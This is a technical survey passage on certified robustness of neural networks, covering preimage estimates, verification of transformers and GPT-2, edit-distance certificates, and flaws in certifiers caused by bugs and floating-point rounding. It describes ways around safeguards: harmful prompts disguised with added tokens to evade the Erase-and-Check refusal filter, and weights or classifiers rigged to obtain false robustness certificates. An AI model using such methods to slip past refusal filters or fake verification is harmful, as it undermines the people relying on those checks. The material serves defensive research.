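The methods described so far start with a region of inputs and bound the outputs. Preimage approximation starts with a required output, such as "stop sign has the highest score", and estimates which inputs in the region produce it. An inner estimate contains only inputs that produce the required output, while an outer estimate contains all such inputs and possibly others.

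Linear bounds give both an inner and an outer estimate of the preimage. In the two-input network with a radius of 1, the lower bound from the previous section gives the inner estimate x₁ > 0.25, which covers 92% of the true preimage. The upper bound on m is 1.5x₁ + 1, which is positive on the whole square, so the outer estimate excludes none of the square.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, which improves such estimates by splitting on unstable ReLUs. It repeatedly takes the piece with the largest difference between the estimate and the preimage, chooses a unit to split on, and computes new linear bounds for the two halves. It chooses the unit mainly by how much looseness the split would remove. The earlier version, *PREMAP* (2024), instead favored splits that divided the sampled inputs evenly. PREMAP2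 also draws new samples when a piece has too few. It can stop at any time with a valid estimate.

The inner estimate is proven to lie within the region, but its volume is not proven, because PREMAP2 measures volumes by sampling. With 2,000 samples, most of the confidence intervals were less than one percentage point wide.

Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 on traffic signs with patches of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, each at a fixed position. The aim was to find, within ten minutes, an inner estimate covering at least 90% of the preimage. PREMAP2 achieved this in 70% of cases for a small convolutional network, compared with 36% for PREMAP and 13% for the input-splitting method from Boetius and colleagues. For a fully connected network, the figures were 85%, 50% and 29%. Patches near the centre of the sign were harder than those near the edge.

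The region can have any shape. In one example, a white triangle imitates a sunbeam across a stop sign. Each pixel in the triangle can take any value from its original to white, because sunlight only adds brightness. Users can also weight the inputs, for instance to favour dark patches in a dark scene.

These results guarantee much less against an attacker than a PatchCleanser certificate does. They concern one patch position at a time, and an estimate that covers 90% of the preimage leaves out some harmless patches as well as all the harmful ones. Most random patches do not change the class, so the preimage usually fills nearly the whole region even if an attacker could easily find a patch that does change it. The method is more useful when robustness fails, because an ordinary verifier then returns only a counterexample. In one such case, *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural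 Networks (Full Version)* (2023) reports a region of guaranteed correct classification that covered 94.9% of the exact preimage.

### Whether norm balls match meaning

A norm ball leaves out many images that mean the same thing as the original, although it is supposed to contain them. If a photograph has a sharp vertical edge between black and white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes a column of 224 pixels from black to white or from white to black. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, about 32 times the common limit of 8/255, and the ℓ2 distance is about 26. A person would hardly notice the shift, but certificates for the usual balls don't cover it.

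A large ball has the opposite problem. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniformly grey image. The usual radius for handwritten digits is 0.3, which lets an attacker erase any stroke with a brightness below 0.6 by darkening the ink and brightening the background by 0.3 each.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes small changes to images that altered the class human labellers assigned but not the class the models predicted. Some of these models had certificates for changes of that size. The paper also reports that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models worse on these images. It attributes the problem partly to the datasets, which contain features that predict the label and survive even large perturbations. A model can rely on these features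 and ignore other details that people use.

One way to bring the region closer to meaning is to build a model that ignores certain transformations. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, study models of points in space, such as molecules or scanned objects. If shifting all the points together never changes the prediction, a certificate for a ball also covers every shifted copy of it. For a smoothed model with certified radius r, the condition on a perturbation Δ becomes

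‖Δ − average movement‖₂ < r

where the average movement is subtracted from each point's own. Moving the whole object then costs an attacker nothing but also achieves nothing. A similar rule holds for rotations. It does not carry over directly to photographs, where rotation requires interpolation between pixels.

### What would justify a radius

Values of ε such as 8/255 make it easier to compare methods, but anyone deploying a system needs a reason for the value they choose. The labels limit how large ε can be. If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, their balls overlap, and no classifier can be correct and robust at both. Checking these distances requires only the dataset, but it cannot establish that ε is small enough, because a ball can contain an image of another class that is not in the dataset. People would also have to check whether the label still holds for the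 most altered images in the ball.

A developer can measure the natural changes that a system will meet. Repeated photographs of a fixed scene show how much the sensor's noise varies, and the play in a camera's mounting limits how far its angle can change. Elboher and colleagues point out that engineers can characterise and partly reduce sensor noise, whereas weather, time of day and scenery vary in effectively unlimited ways. Setting a range for brightness therefore requires data from many operating conditions.

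If the changes come from an attacker, the limit on them should follow from what the attacker can do. A sticker's size physically limits the attack, although the 1% to 3% of pixels that *CertMask* (2025) and other patch defences use on ImageNet is also a convention. An attacker who can edit the image file can replace the whole image, so a small ε makes sense only if the attacker needs to avoid being noticed.

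Real changes also occur together, so a realistic region has to combine several. A certificate for exact rotations doesn't cover a rotated photograph with one altered pixel. Elboher and colleagues' encoding allows noise and brightness to vary together. TSS certified 26.6% of ImageNet photographs for rotations of up to 30°, brightness changes of up to 20% and an additional ℓ2 perturbation of up to 0.05, compared with 30.4% for rotation alone. Spread evenly over the image, an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.05 changes each pixel value by only about a thirtieth of a brightness step.

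## Transformers and language models

The networks in the preceding sections mostly use weights that stay fixed after training. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image classifiers, compute some of their weights from each input, which makes their outputs much harder to bound. Text adds another difficulty because it has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness.

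A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each one by a vector, its embedding. Attention layers then move information between tokens. If the rows of X hold the token vectors, one attention "head" computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V, with Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V

Here the W's are trained matrices and d is the width of the head. Softmax turns each row of scores s into positive weights that add up to 1, with weight j equal to exp(s_j) / Σᵣ exp(sᵣ). Each token's output is therefore a weighted average of the rows of V, and the weights depend on products of one part of the input with another.

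### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this function has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs are unbounded. Three tokens with one number each, 0, t and −t, are enough to show why. Set all the trained weights to 1. The first token's scores are all zero, so it weighs the three tokens equally and outputs their average, 0. If the first token changes from 0 to a small δ, its scores for the other two become δt and −δt, and its output grows at the rate

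(1 + 2t²) / 3

The rate is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and no constant bounds it for every t. In general, the rate grows with the variance of the tokens, because the softmax switches quickly between tokens that are widely spread.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded, and most transformers do bound them. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each token vector and divides by its standard deviation, which limits the vector's length. But Luo and colleagues note that the known bounds for attention grow with both the size of the inputs and the number of tokens. Layer normalisation also has a large Lipschitz constant, since dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies any change. Implementations typically add 0.00001 to the variance before taking the square root, which limits the magnification to a factor of about 316 per layer.

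Kim and colleagues instead replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance, −‖q − k‖², and used the same matrix for queries and keys. In the three-token example, the rate never exceeds about 1.65, because distant tokens get almost no weight. The guaranteed ℓ2 constant still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as √N · ln N. For 1,000 tokens and heads of width 64, it is about 74 times a factor that depends on the trained weights. In a deep network, these constants multiply across layers.

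Another replacement is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. LipsFormer uses it with a version of layer normalisation that only subtracts the mean. Cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths, so it needs a small added constant to stay Lipschitz near zero. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that LipsFormer's official code sets this constant to zero, which may make a Lipschitz bound impossible.

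Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers whose weight matrices stay within a limit throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter language model with a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. A version that matched the ordinary model's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which would give a certified radius of practically zero. This bound is probably very loose. On one large batch of text, the largest internal value in this version was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

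The strongest Lipschitz image networks, such as LipNeXt, avoid the problem by using shifts instead of attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) similarly presents a shift-based vision transformer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Bounds through products, softmax and normalisation

Verification requires only bounds that hold within one perturbation region, not a global Lipschitz constant. Linear bound propagation can provide these bounds, but for transformers it must also bound operations that ReLU networks lack.

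The first is the product of a query value q and a key value k. If q is at least q_L and k is at least k_L, then (q − q_L)(k − k_L) cannot be negative, and expanding it gives a linear lower bound:

qk ≥ k_L·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_L

The plane built from the lower limits of q and k differs from their product by exactly (q − q_L)(k − k_L). This error is zero when either value is at its lower limit and largest when both are at their upper limits. The upper limits give a second plane with the opposite pattern of errors. If q and k both range from −1 to 1, each plane gives −1 at the centre, where the true product is 0. An attention score adds up one such product for every dimension of the head, so the errors accumulate.

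Earlier verifiers always used the first plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) mix the two planes in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. Gradient ascent tunes the mixing weight α, between 0 and 1, for each product. Every mixture is a valid bound, as with the adjustable ReLU slopes in α-CROWN. They tested sentiment classifiers on changes to the embedding of one word. The gain was small with one layer, but with six layers the largest ε they could verify was up to 3.6 times the earlier maximum. On TinyBERT, a compact pretrained language model with four layers, it was up to 2.7 times the earlier maximum.

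Softmax comes next. Suppose the verifier knows only a range for each score, and the later layers multiply the attention weights by coefficients c_j. It needs the smallest possible value of

Σ c_j exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_j)

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this problem exactly. The expression is a weighted average of the coefficients, so raising a score lowers the average only if that score's coefficient is below it. In the worst case, all scores with coefficients below some threshold are at their upper limits and the rest are at their lower limits. After sorting the coefficients, the verifier has to try only K + 1 thresholds for K tokens, instead of 2ᴷ combinations of limits.

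For example, if the coefficients are −1, 0 and 2 and every score is between −0.5 and 0.5, the four candidates are 0.33, −0.15, −0.11 and 0.33, so the minimum is −0.15. No method that uses only the ranges can prove a higher bound.

On small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, treating softmax exactly raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3% to 77.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03. With all ten digits and a radius of 0.02, the share rose from 3.3% to only 12.9%. Other errors remain because the ranges don't capture how scores vary together, and the verifier still combines worst cases for different tokens that no single input produces together.

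Exact solvers based on linear arithmetic cannot represent the exponentials in softmax or the divisions in layer normalisation (*Certified Mechanistic Edits*, 2026). Splitting is also less effective than for ReLU, because an exponential is still curved on each side of the split, where a ReLU would be exactly linear. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) therefore has to choose where to split each function as well as which function to split.

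### The largest verified transformers

The vision transformers in the verification competition were designed to be easy to verify. Kaulen and colleagues describe two networks, one with two layers and one with three, that classify CIFAR-10 images with about 60% accuracy. One divides each image into four patches and the other into 16. Both use batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear function after training, instead of layer normalisation. Even so, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the 2026 problems unsolved after 100 seconds each, at an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/255.

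Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed much larger networks, including GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They write each quantity as a polynomial in the perturbation, which keeps the products of queries and keys instead of replacing them with planes. They prove that one token keeps the highest attention weight by bounding the difference between its score and each other token's score. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so this step needs no bound on softmax.

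Polynomials become too large after a few layers, so for deeper layers the method replaces all earlier layers with a linear approximation at the original input, plus an allowance for the error. The table gives results for changes of up to ε in every embedding value of every token.

| Model and property | ε | Certified | Withstood attacks | Time per input | Error allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
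| BERT-tiny, sentiment label | 0.002 | 95.0% | 98.0% | 0.7 s | sampled |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters), top attention target in layer 1 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 s | proven |
| GPT-2, top attention target in layer 2 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s | sampled |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million), top attention target in layer 2 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 min | sampled |
| GPT-2, next token against the 20 likeliest candidates | 0.002 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 18 s | sampled |

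Zhang and colleagues call all these certificates sound, but for the rows marked "sampled" in the last column, they estimated the maximum error from random points and multiplied it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The true maximum could be larger, so these rows are evidence of robustness, not proof. A search for counterexamples found none in 450 tests. There is also a proven bound on the error, but it is much looser. On a small four-layer model, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the proven bound.

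The method certified GPT-2's next token against its whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for only 20 of 50 inputs, mainly because it uses a cruder bound for the less likely tokens.

### From one input to a neighbourhood

This method is mainly meant to test findings from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what individual parts of a network do. Researchers usually observe an attention head on single inputs, so they do not know whether its behaviour stays the same when those inputs change slightly.

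Wang and colleagues identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to earlier copies of a repeated word. Zhang and colleagues later tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. At ε = 0.0005, they certified one head's top attention target on all 60 sentences and the other's on only one. At ε = 0.002, they could not certify either head on any sentence. A loose bound can cause a missing certificate, but first-layer bounds were close to the attack results overall, so much of the difference between the heads is probably real. The second head was also less consistent without any perturbation, picking out the repeated name in only 36 sentences.

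The method can also prove bounds on the total attention given to a group of tokens, because the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. The first and third total at least 0.7, so the second is at most 0.3 and the first is always larger. Without the constraint on the sum, the ranges would allow the first two to both be 0.5.

### What counts as a small change to text

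All the GPT-2 results use balls around embeddings, which are the easiest regions to define for a language model. Each chosen token's vector can move by up to ε in some norm. Almost no point in such a ball corresponds to text, because a vocabulary is a finite set of points. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Their balls therefore contain no text except the original.

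A larger ball might contain other words, but not necessarily synonyms. Words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences, while a synonym can lie further away. A ball also never covers inserting or deleting a word, because that changes the number of tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a region made up of all mixtures of the embeddings of five paraphrases of a sentence. This region was up to 3,500 times as wide as the balls. On BERT-tiny, the two attention heads they compared had passed every test over the balls. But over the paraphrase region, one head kept its top attention target in 43% to 57% of cases and the other in 0% to 57%. The region contains real alternative sentences, but only the five that someone wrote, which must all have the same number of tokens.

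Under word substitution, the perturbation region contains only real texts. Each word has a list of permitted replacements, and the guarantee covers every combination. If each word in a 20-word review has eight replacements, there are 160 ways to change one word and 12,160 ways to change exactly two. A program can run the classifier on all of these, which gives an exact answer for any architecture. But there are about 10¹⁹ combinations when any number of the 20 words can change, so larger regions need bounds. A verifier can enclose the embeddings of each word's replacements in a box and propagate the boxes through the network, but the boxes also include many points that are not words.

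Character edits cover typing errors and deliberate misspellings. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, a 100-character sentence has roughly 5,400 neighbours at distance 1 and about 15 million at distance 2.

### Certificates for edits

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid listing every text within the allowed number of edits by bounding how much one edit can change a classifier's scores. Their classifiers apply convolutions to the characters and sum the results over all positions. If a single convolution reads three characters at a time, inserting a character removes at most two of the old three-character windows and creates three new ones. The other windows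 only move, which doesn't affect the sum, so the total can change by only a limited amount.

One method limits a text classifier's Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance. Training keeps the constant at 1, so a single prediction is enough to calculate a number of edits that provably cannot change it. On AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic, the method certified 38.8% of texts at distance 1 and 13.9% at distance 2, and was about 10,000 times faster than earlier approaches. These results are for convolutional classifiers. The method needs a bound for each layer, which ordinary attention does not provide.

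Randomised smoothing works with any architecture if random deletion replaces Gaussian noise. The smoothed classifier deletes each word independently with probability q, classifies what is left, and takes a majority vote over many copies. Suppose an attacker makes r edits. With probability qʳ, the deletions remove every edited word, and the original and altered texts then leave the same remainder. The edits can thus change the probability of any class by at most 1 − qʳ. If the leading class has probability p, it keeps its majority as long as

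qʳ > 3/2 − p

With q = 0.9 and p = 0.95, this guarantees that no five insertions, deletions or replacements can change the label. Masking words instead of deleting them gives the same formula, but the guarantee then covers only replacements, because an insertion or deletion shifts every later word.

The classifier has to work with very little text. Even if it is always right, certifying three edits needs a deletion rate q of at least 0.794, which leaves about four words of a 20-word review. The method is better suited to long, redundant inputs. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) applied random deletion to a malware detector and certified 91% of files against 128 edited bytes. By the formula above, that takes a deletion rate of about 99.5%.

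A language model can fill in the gaps in natural text before classification without invalidating the certificate, much as diffusion models denoise images. But processing 100,000 copies at one second each would take more than a day.

### Models with billions of parameters

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that formal verification still works only for small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Current guarantees for models of that size treat them as black boxes. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi observe that these guarantees cover a wrapper around the model, a distribution of prompts or a record of the model's actions, rather than the worst case of the network's own computation.

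Erase-and-Check, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a wrapper designed to make a language model refuse harmful prompts even when an attacker has disguised them. It uses a separate filter to label prompts as harmful or harmless. Suppose an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. Erase-and-Check runs the filter on the full prompt, then removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. It refuses the request if the filter labels any version as harmful. One of these versions is the original prompt, so the attack fails if the filter recognises that prompt as harmful.

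Proving that the filter will catch a harmful prompt with up to d tokens added at the end takes d + 1 calls to the filter, regardless of the language model's size. If the added tokens can be anywhere, the filter has to check the prompt with every possible subset of up to d tokens removed. For a 50-token prompt with up to three added tokens, that means 20,876 calls. The guarantee applies only to harmful prompts, so a harmless prompt is refused if the filter judges any shortened version of it harmful. The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful requests that have been reworded.

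Sampling can also give PAC guarantees for a model's answers to random variants of a prompt. If 44 random variants produce no failures, the failure rate is below 10% with 99% confidence. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses related statistical bounds to certify examples up to a failure ratio of 10%. It could certify unmodified models only on some tasks and to a limited extent, but additional processing to reduce bias substantially raised the share of certified examples. As with images, these guarantees do not cover an attacker who searches for the worst variant.

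| Approach | What the guarantee covers | Permitted changes | Calls per guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-Check | a refusal, through the filter's label | up to d tokens added at the end | d + 1 |
| Random deletion | a label from the smoothed classifier | any r word edits | up to about 100,000 |
| Random variants | the share of correct answers | variants from a chosen distribution | 44 without a failure, for 10% at 99% confidence |

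Full answers are harder to certify than labels or refusals. If a model always chooses the most likely token, its answer can be certified one token at a time, because each step continues from the same partial answer as long as the earlier tokens are unchanged. But a 100-token answer then needs 100 proofs, and if each succeeded independently 99% of the time, all of them would succeed for only 37% of answers. Zhang and colleagues reached 40% for GPT-2's full vocabulary, and at that rate practically no 100-token answers would be certified.

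Requiring identical text is also stricter than most users need, since many wordings of an answer are equally good. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) distinguishes stability, where the output does not change, from validity, where it does not change to a specific harmful output. Its certificates cover altered training examples rather than altered prompts, but the distinction applies to both. Validity is easiest to define when a model calls another program, because a developer can list the harmful commands and parameters.

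## Whether the guarantee holds for the running program

A robustness theorem applies to a network that computes with real numbers, but a deployed network is a program that rounds almost every result. The certifier is also a program, and it can round or contain mistakes. A certificate can therefore fail to hold for the running program even if the mathematics behind it is correct.

### Flaws in a working certifier

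GloRo, the training method that builds certificates into the loss, comes with code that computes Lipschitz constants and certifies inputs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make this code issue false certificates.

The most serious flaw was in power iteration, which the code uses to measure how much a layer can stretch a vector. Power iteration starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by MᵀM, where M is the layer's weight matrix, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that M stretches most, and the length of Mv then gives the stretch factor. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length before rescaling. This is harmless with ordinary weights, but for a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵ the length is 10⁻¹⁰, and the code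 underestimated the Lipschitz constant by 6%.

To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. The two changes cancel, so the network was no more robust, but the code's estimate of its Lipschitz constant fell sharply. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, the code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42%, almost equal to the network's ordinary accuracy of 98.45%. Attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 images that the code had certified, out of 10,000 in the test set.

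The code also mishandled ties. When it compared the predicted class with the other classes, it left out every class whose score equalled the top score. If all the scores were equal, no classes remained to compare, so the code certified the input at any radius, even though the input lay on a decision boundary. An attacker with the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent. The third flaw was a rounding error that, with weights near 10⁻³⁸, made the code compute a Lipschitz constant of zero and certify every input.

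### Bounds from below and from above

The code would still be unsound with these mistakes corrected, because power iteration approaches the Lipschitz constant from below. No vector stretches by more than the constant, so every estimate is at most the true value. Stopping early therefore underestimates the constant, which makes the certified radius too large.

Gram iteration approaches the constant from above. It uses the Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the Lipschitz constant. Replacing M with MᵀM squares the constant, so after n replacements

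Lipschitz constant of M ≤ ‖Mₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ), with M₀ = M and Mₖ₊₁ = MₖᵀMₖ

Each replacement increases the largest stretch factor relative to the others, which tightens the bound. The table applies both methods to the layer a₁ = x₁ + 3x₂, a₂ = x₁ − 3x₂ from an earlier section, whose true constant is 3√2, or 4.2426.

| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1623 | 4.4721 |
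| 1 | 4.2196 | 4.2557 |
| 2 | 4.2424 | 4.2427 |

Power iteration starting from the vector (1, 0) would stay at 1.41 forever, because that vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool that checks proofs about the code. The certifier uses Gram iteration with exact fractions, and whenever it rounds a number, it adds a bound on the error. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, it certified 95.74% of the test images, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's code, so ensuring soundness barely reduced the number of certified images. Each check takes about 8 milliseconds. Computing the Lipschitz bounds beforehand took 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

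### Rounding in the network

This verified certifier still treats the network as if it computed with real numbers. Many networks run in float32, a format that keeps 24 significant binary digits. Near 1,000,000, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a program rounds 1,000,000.03 to 1,000,000.

Floating-point rounding can invalidate a certificate. Suppose a network with one input computes h = ReLU(x + 1,000,000), outputs h − 1,000,000, and answers "stop sign" if the output is positive. In real arithmetic the output is x, so the Lipschitz constant is 1, and at x = 0.1 a certificate for ε = 0.08 is valid. In float32, however, rounding makes the output exactly 0 for the input 0.03, so the answer changes inside the certified region.

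Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for such failures in the verified certifier's results. Murray used an attack to cross the decision boundary from a test image, then searched along the line back for a certified point with a differently classified point inside its certified ball. The search found 30 such pairs for each of three networks in each number format. Other researchers had already found false certificates from complete verifiers, whose bounds leave no slack. Murray's results show that a Lipschitz certifier can also produce them, even though it usually underestimates robustness and this slack might have absorbed the rounding.

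| Format | Significant binary digits | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 24 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The float32 radii are too small to matter in practice, while the largest float16 radius allows a change of about two brightness steps in one pixel value. Murray attacked the certified test images at the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, and refuted none of the float32 certificates.

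The result was different when Murray tampered with the weights, using the same trick as in the one-input example. Adding 1,000,000 to every unit in the digit network's last hidden layer, and cancelling the effect at the output, lowered accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 images at ε = 0.3, but the attack refuted 24 of those certificates. On CIFAR-10 it refuted 370, or 7.9% of the total. Attacks can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher. For float32, then, rounding is mainly a danger when the weights come from an untrusted source.

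### A check that allows for rounding

Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the running program has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant of the real-number network and bounds the rounding separately. The certificate is sound if, for every rival class,

computed margin − Lε − E₀ − E_ε > 0

Here L is a Lipschitz constant for the exact margin over that class, valid throughout the ball. E₀ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E_ε bounds it at every input in the ball. The proof needs both because it goes from the computed margin to the exact one at the original input, then from the exact margin to the computed one at the altered input. It also requires that no calculation in the ball exceeds the largest number the format can hold, and that the activation function adds no rounding error, which is true of ReLU but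 not of the sigmoid.

In the one-input example, the rounding error is at most 0.03125 everywhere in the ball, and the computed output at x = 0.1 is 0.125. The left side is 0.125 − 0.08 − 0.0625 = −0.0175, so the check correctly issues no certificate. It also rejected every false certificate that Murray had found.

The error bounds grow from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly its own Lipschitz constant, then adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The table shows the effect on certified accuracy in float32. For the last column, Murray ran each network in float64 and measured how far the float32 values differed from the float64 values.

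| Data | ε | Ignoring rounding | Sound | Sound, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Letters and digits (62 classes) | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The CIFAR-10 network has the same hidden layers as the 62-class one, but its inputs are about 207 times as long as the certified radius, compared with 35 times for the letters and digits. This difference, rather than network size, explains the loss. Allowing for rounding loses no certificates in float64, but in float16 the check certifies no inputs.

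Murray also runs Gram iteration in float64 with a bound on its rounding error, which cuts the preparation for CIFAR-10 from 19 hours to 20 seconds. The proofs are machine-checked, but the Python program that applies them is not.

Allowing for rounding can reduce certified accuracy much more in bound propagation. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, adds an error term for every multiplication. On the CIFAR-10 network, its certified accuracy fell from 41.3% to 3.0% in float32, even after Murray changed GPUPoly to count less rounding than it should. α,β-CROWN and most other leading verifiers assume real arithmetic throughout. PyRAT allows for rounding, but Ladner and colleagues list this guarantee only for its runs on CPUs. Murray's largest network has about four million parameters, far fewer than Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt, which trains in low precision.

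### Rounding in randomised smoothing

Smoothing has a different weakness. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) demonstrates it with a base model that takes one number x and returns class 1 if the computed value of (x − a) + a equals x, where a = 210/255. This equality always holds in real arithmetic, but in floating point it holds for practically all noisy copies of a and only 46% of noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around a, yet the smoothed classifier returns a different class at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

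The smoothing proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of an input and those of its neighbours. Rounding reduces this overlap because the last digits of a noisy value give some information about the original value. One pixel gives little information, but it accumulates over a whole image. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein could find a neighbour within 2/255 such that a noisy copy of the image had less than about a one in five million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the neighbour.

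They used this to rig a two-class classifier that had 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at radius 3, although every image had an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could fake a certification result this way if it knew the test images. On ordinary classifiers, they found no substantial difference between sound and unsound certificates.

Their repair rounds each noisy pixel value to a whole brightness step. The program uses random integers to draw the rounded value directly from a table of probabilities, instead of adding noise and then rounding, so no trace of the original remains. The theorem stays valid because the rounding counts as the first step of the base model. In the one-number example, the certified radius falls to 0.6.

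Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 if all images share the same noise samples. Sharing keeps each certificate valid, but an unlucky sample can then affect many images. Generating fresh noise for every image raises the time to 32 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 9 seconds to 129 on ImageNet.

### Catching verifiers' mistakes

General verifiers are much larger programs than Lipschitz certifiers, and they contain bugs too. *SoundnessBench* (2024) used planted counterexamples to expose errors in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. The annual competition also includes a test with known answers, 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable 3-SAT puzzles written as networks.

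On other problems, the organisers depend on disagreement between tools, so a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the counterexample through the network with fixed software. Earlier contests allowed a small numerical tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, under which a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it meets every condition exactly. A counterexample with a valid input whose output misses the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴ still earns points but does not count against the other tool.

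A more reliable approach is to have the verifier output its proof for a separate program to check. For the earlier branch-and-bound example, the proof would list each case and the inequalities that settle it. The checker only has to do the arithmetic and confirm that no case is missing.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that checking a verifier's proofs is easier than verifying the verifier, because a mature verifier is a complex library that would be close to impossible to verify directly, while a checker can be simple. The checker still has to be reliable, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) combined Marabou with a solver for logic problems to produce proofs in a standard format that an independent checker can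 read. Their tool produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases.

Proofs use a lot of memory, and verifiers must turn off some of their time-saving methods to produce them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a way to remove unneeded steps, which shrank proofs by 37% to 82% on average and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) splits the proof into two parts. One shows that the property holds for a smaller, simplified network, and the other shows that this network's outputs include all those of the original.

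### Valid certificates that mislead

Even a certificate that holds for the running program covers only the ball around one input. Certified accuracy on a test set is therefore only an estimate of certified accuracy on future inputs. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about one percentage point either way. The estimate fails if future images come from a different source, such as another camera. A system can instead certify each new input as it arrives, which is practical for Lipschitz networks but rarely for smoothing or branch and bound.

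But Cullen and colleagues warn that an input an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can alter an image so that it receives a large certificate for a wrong class.

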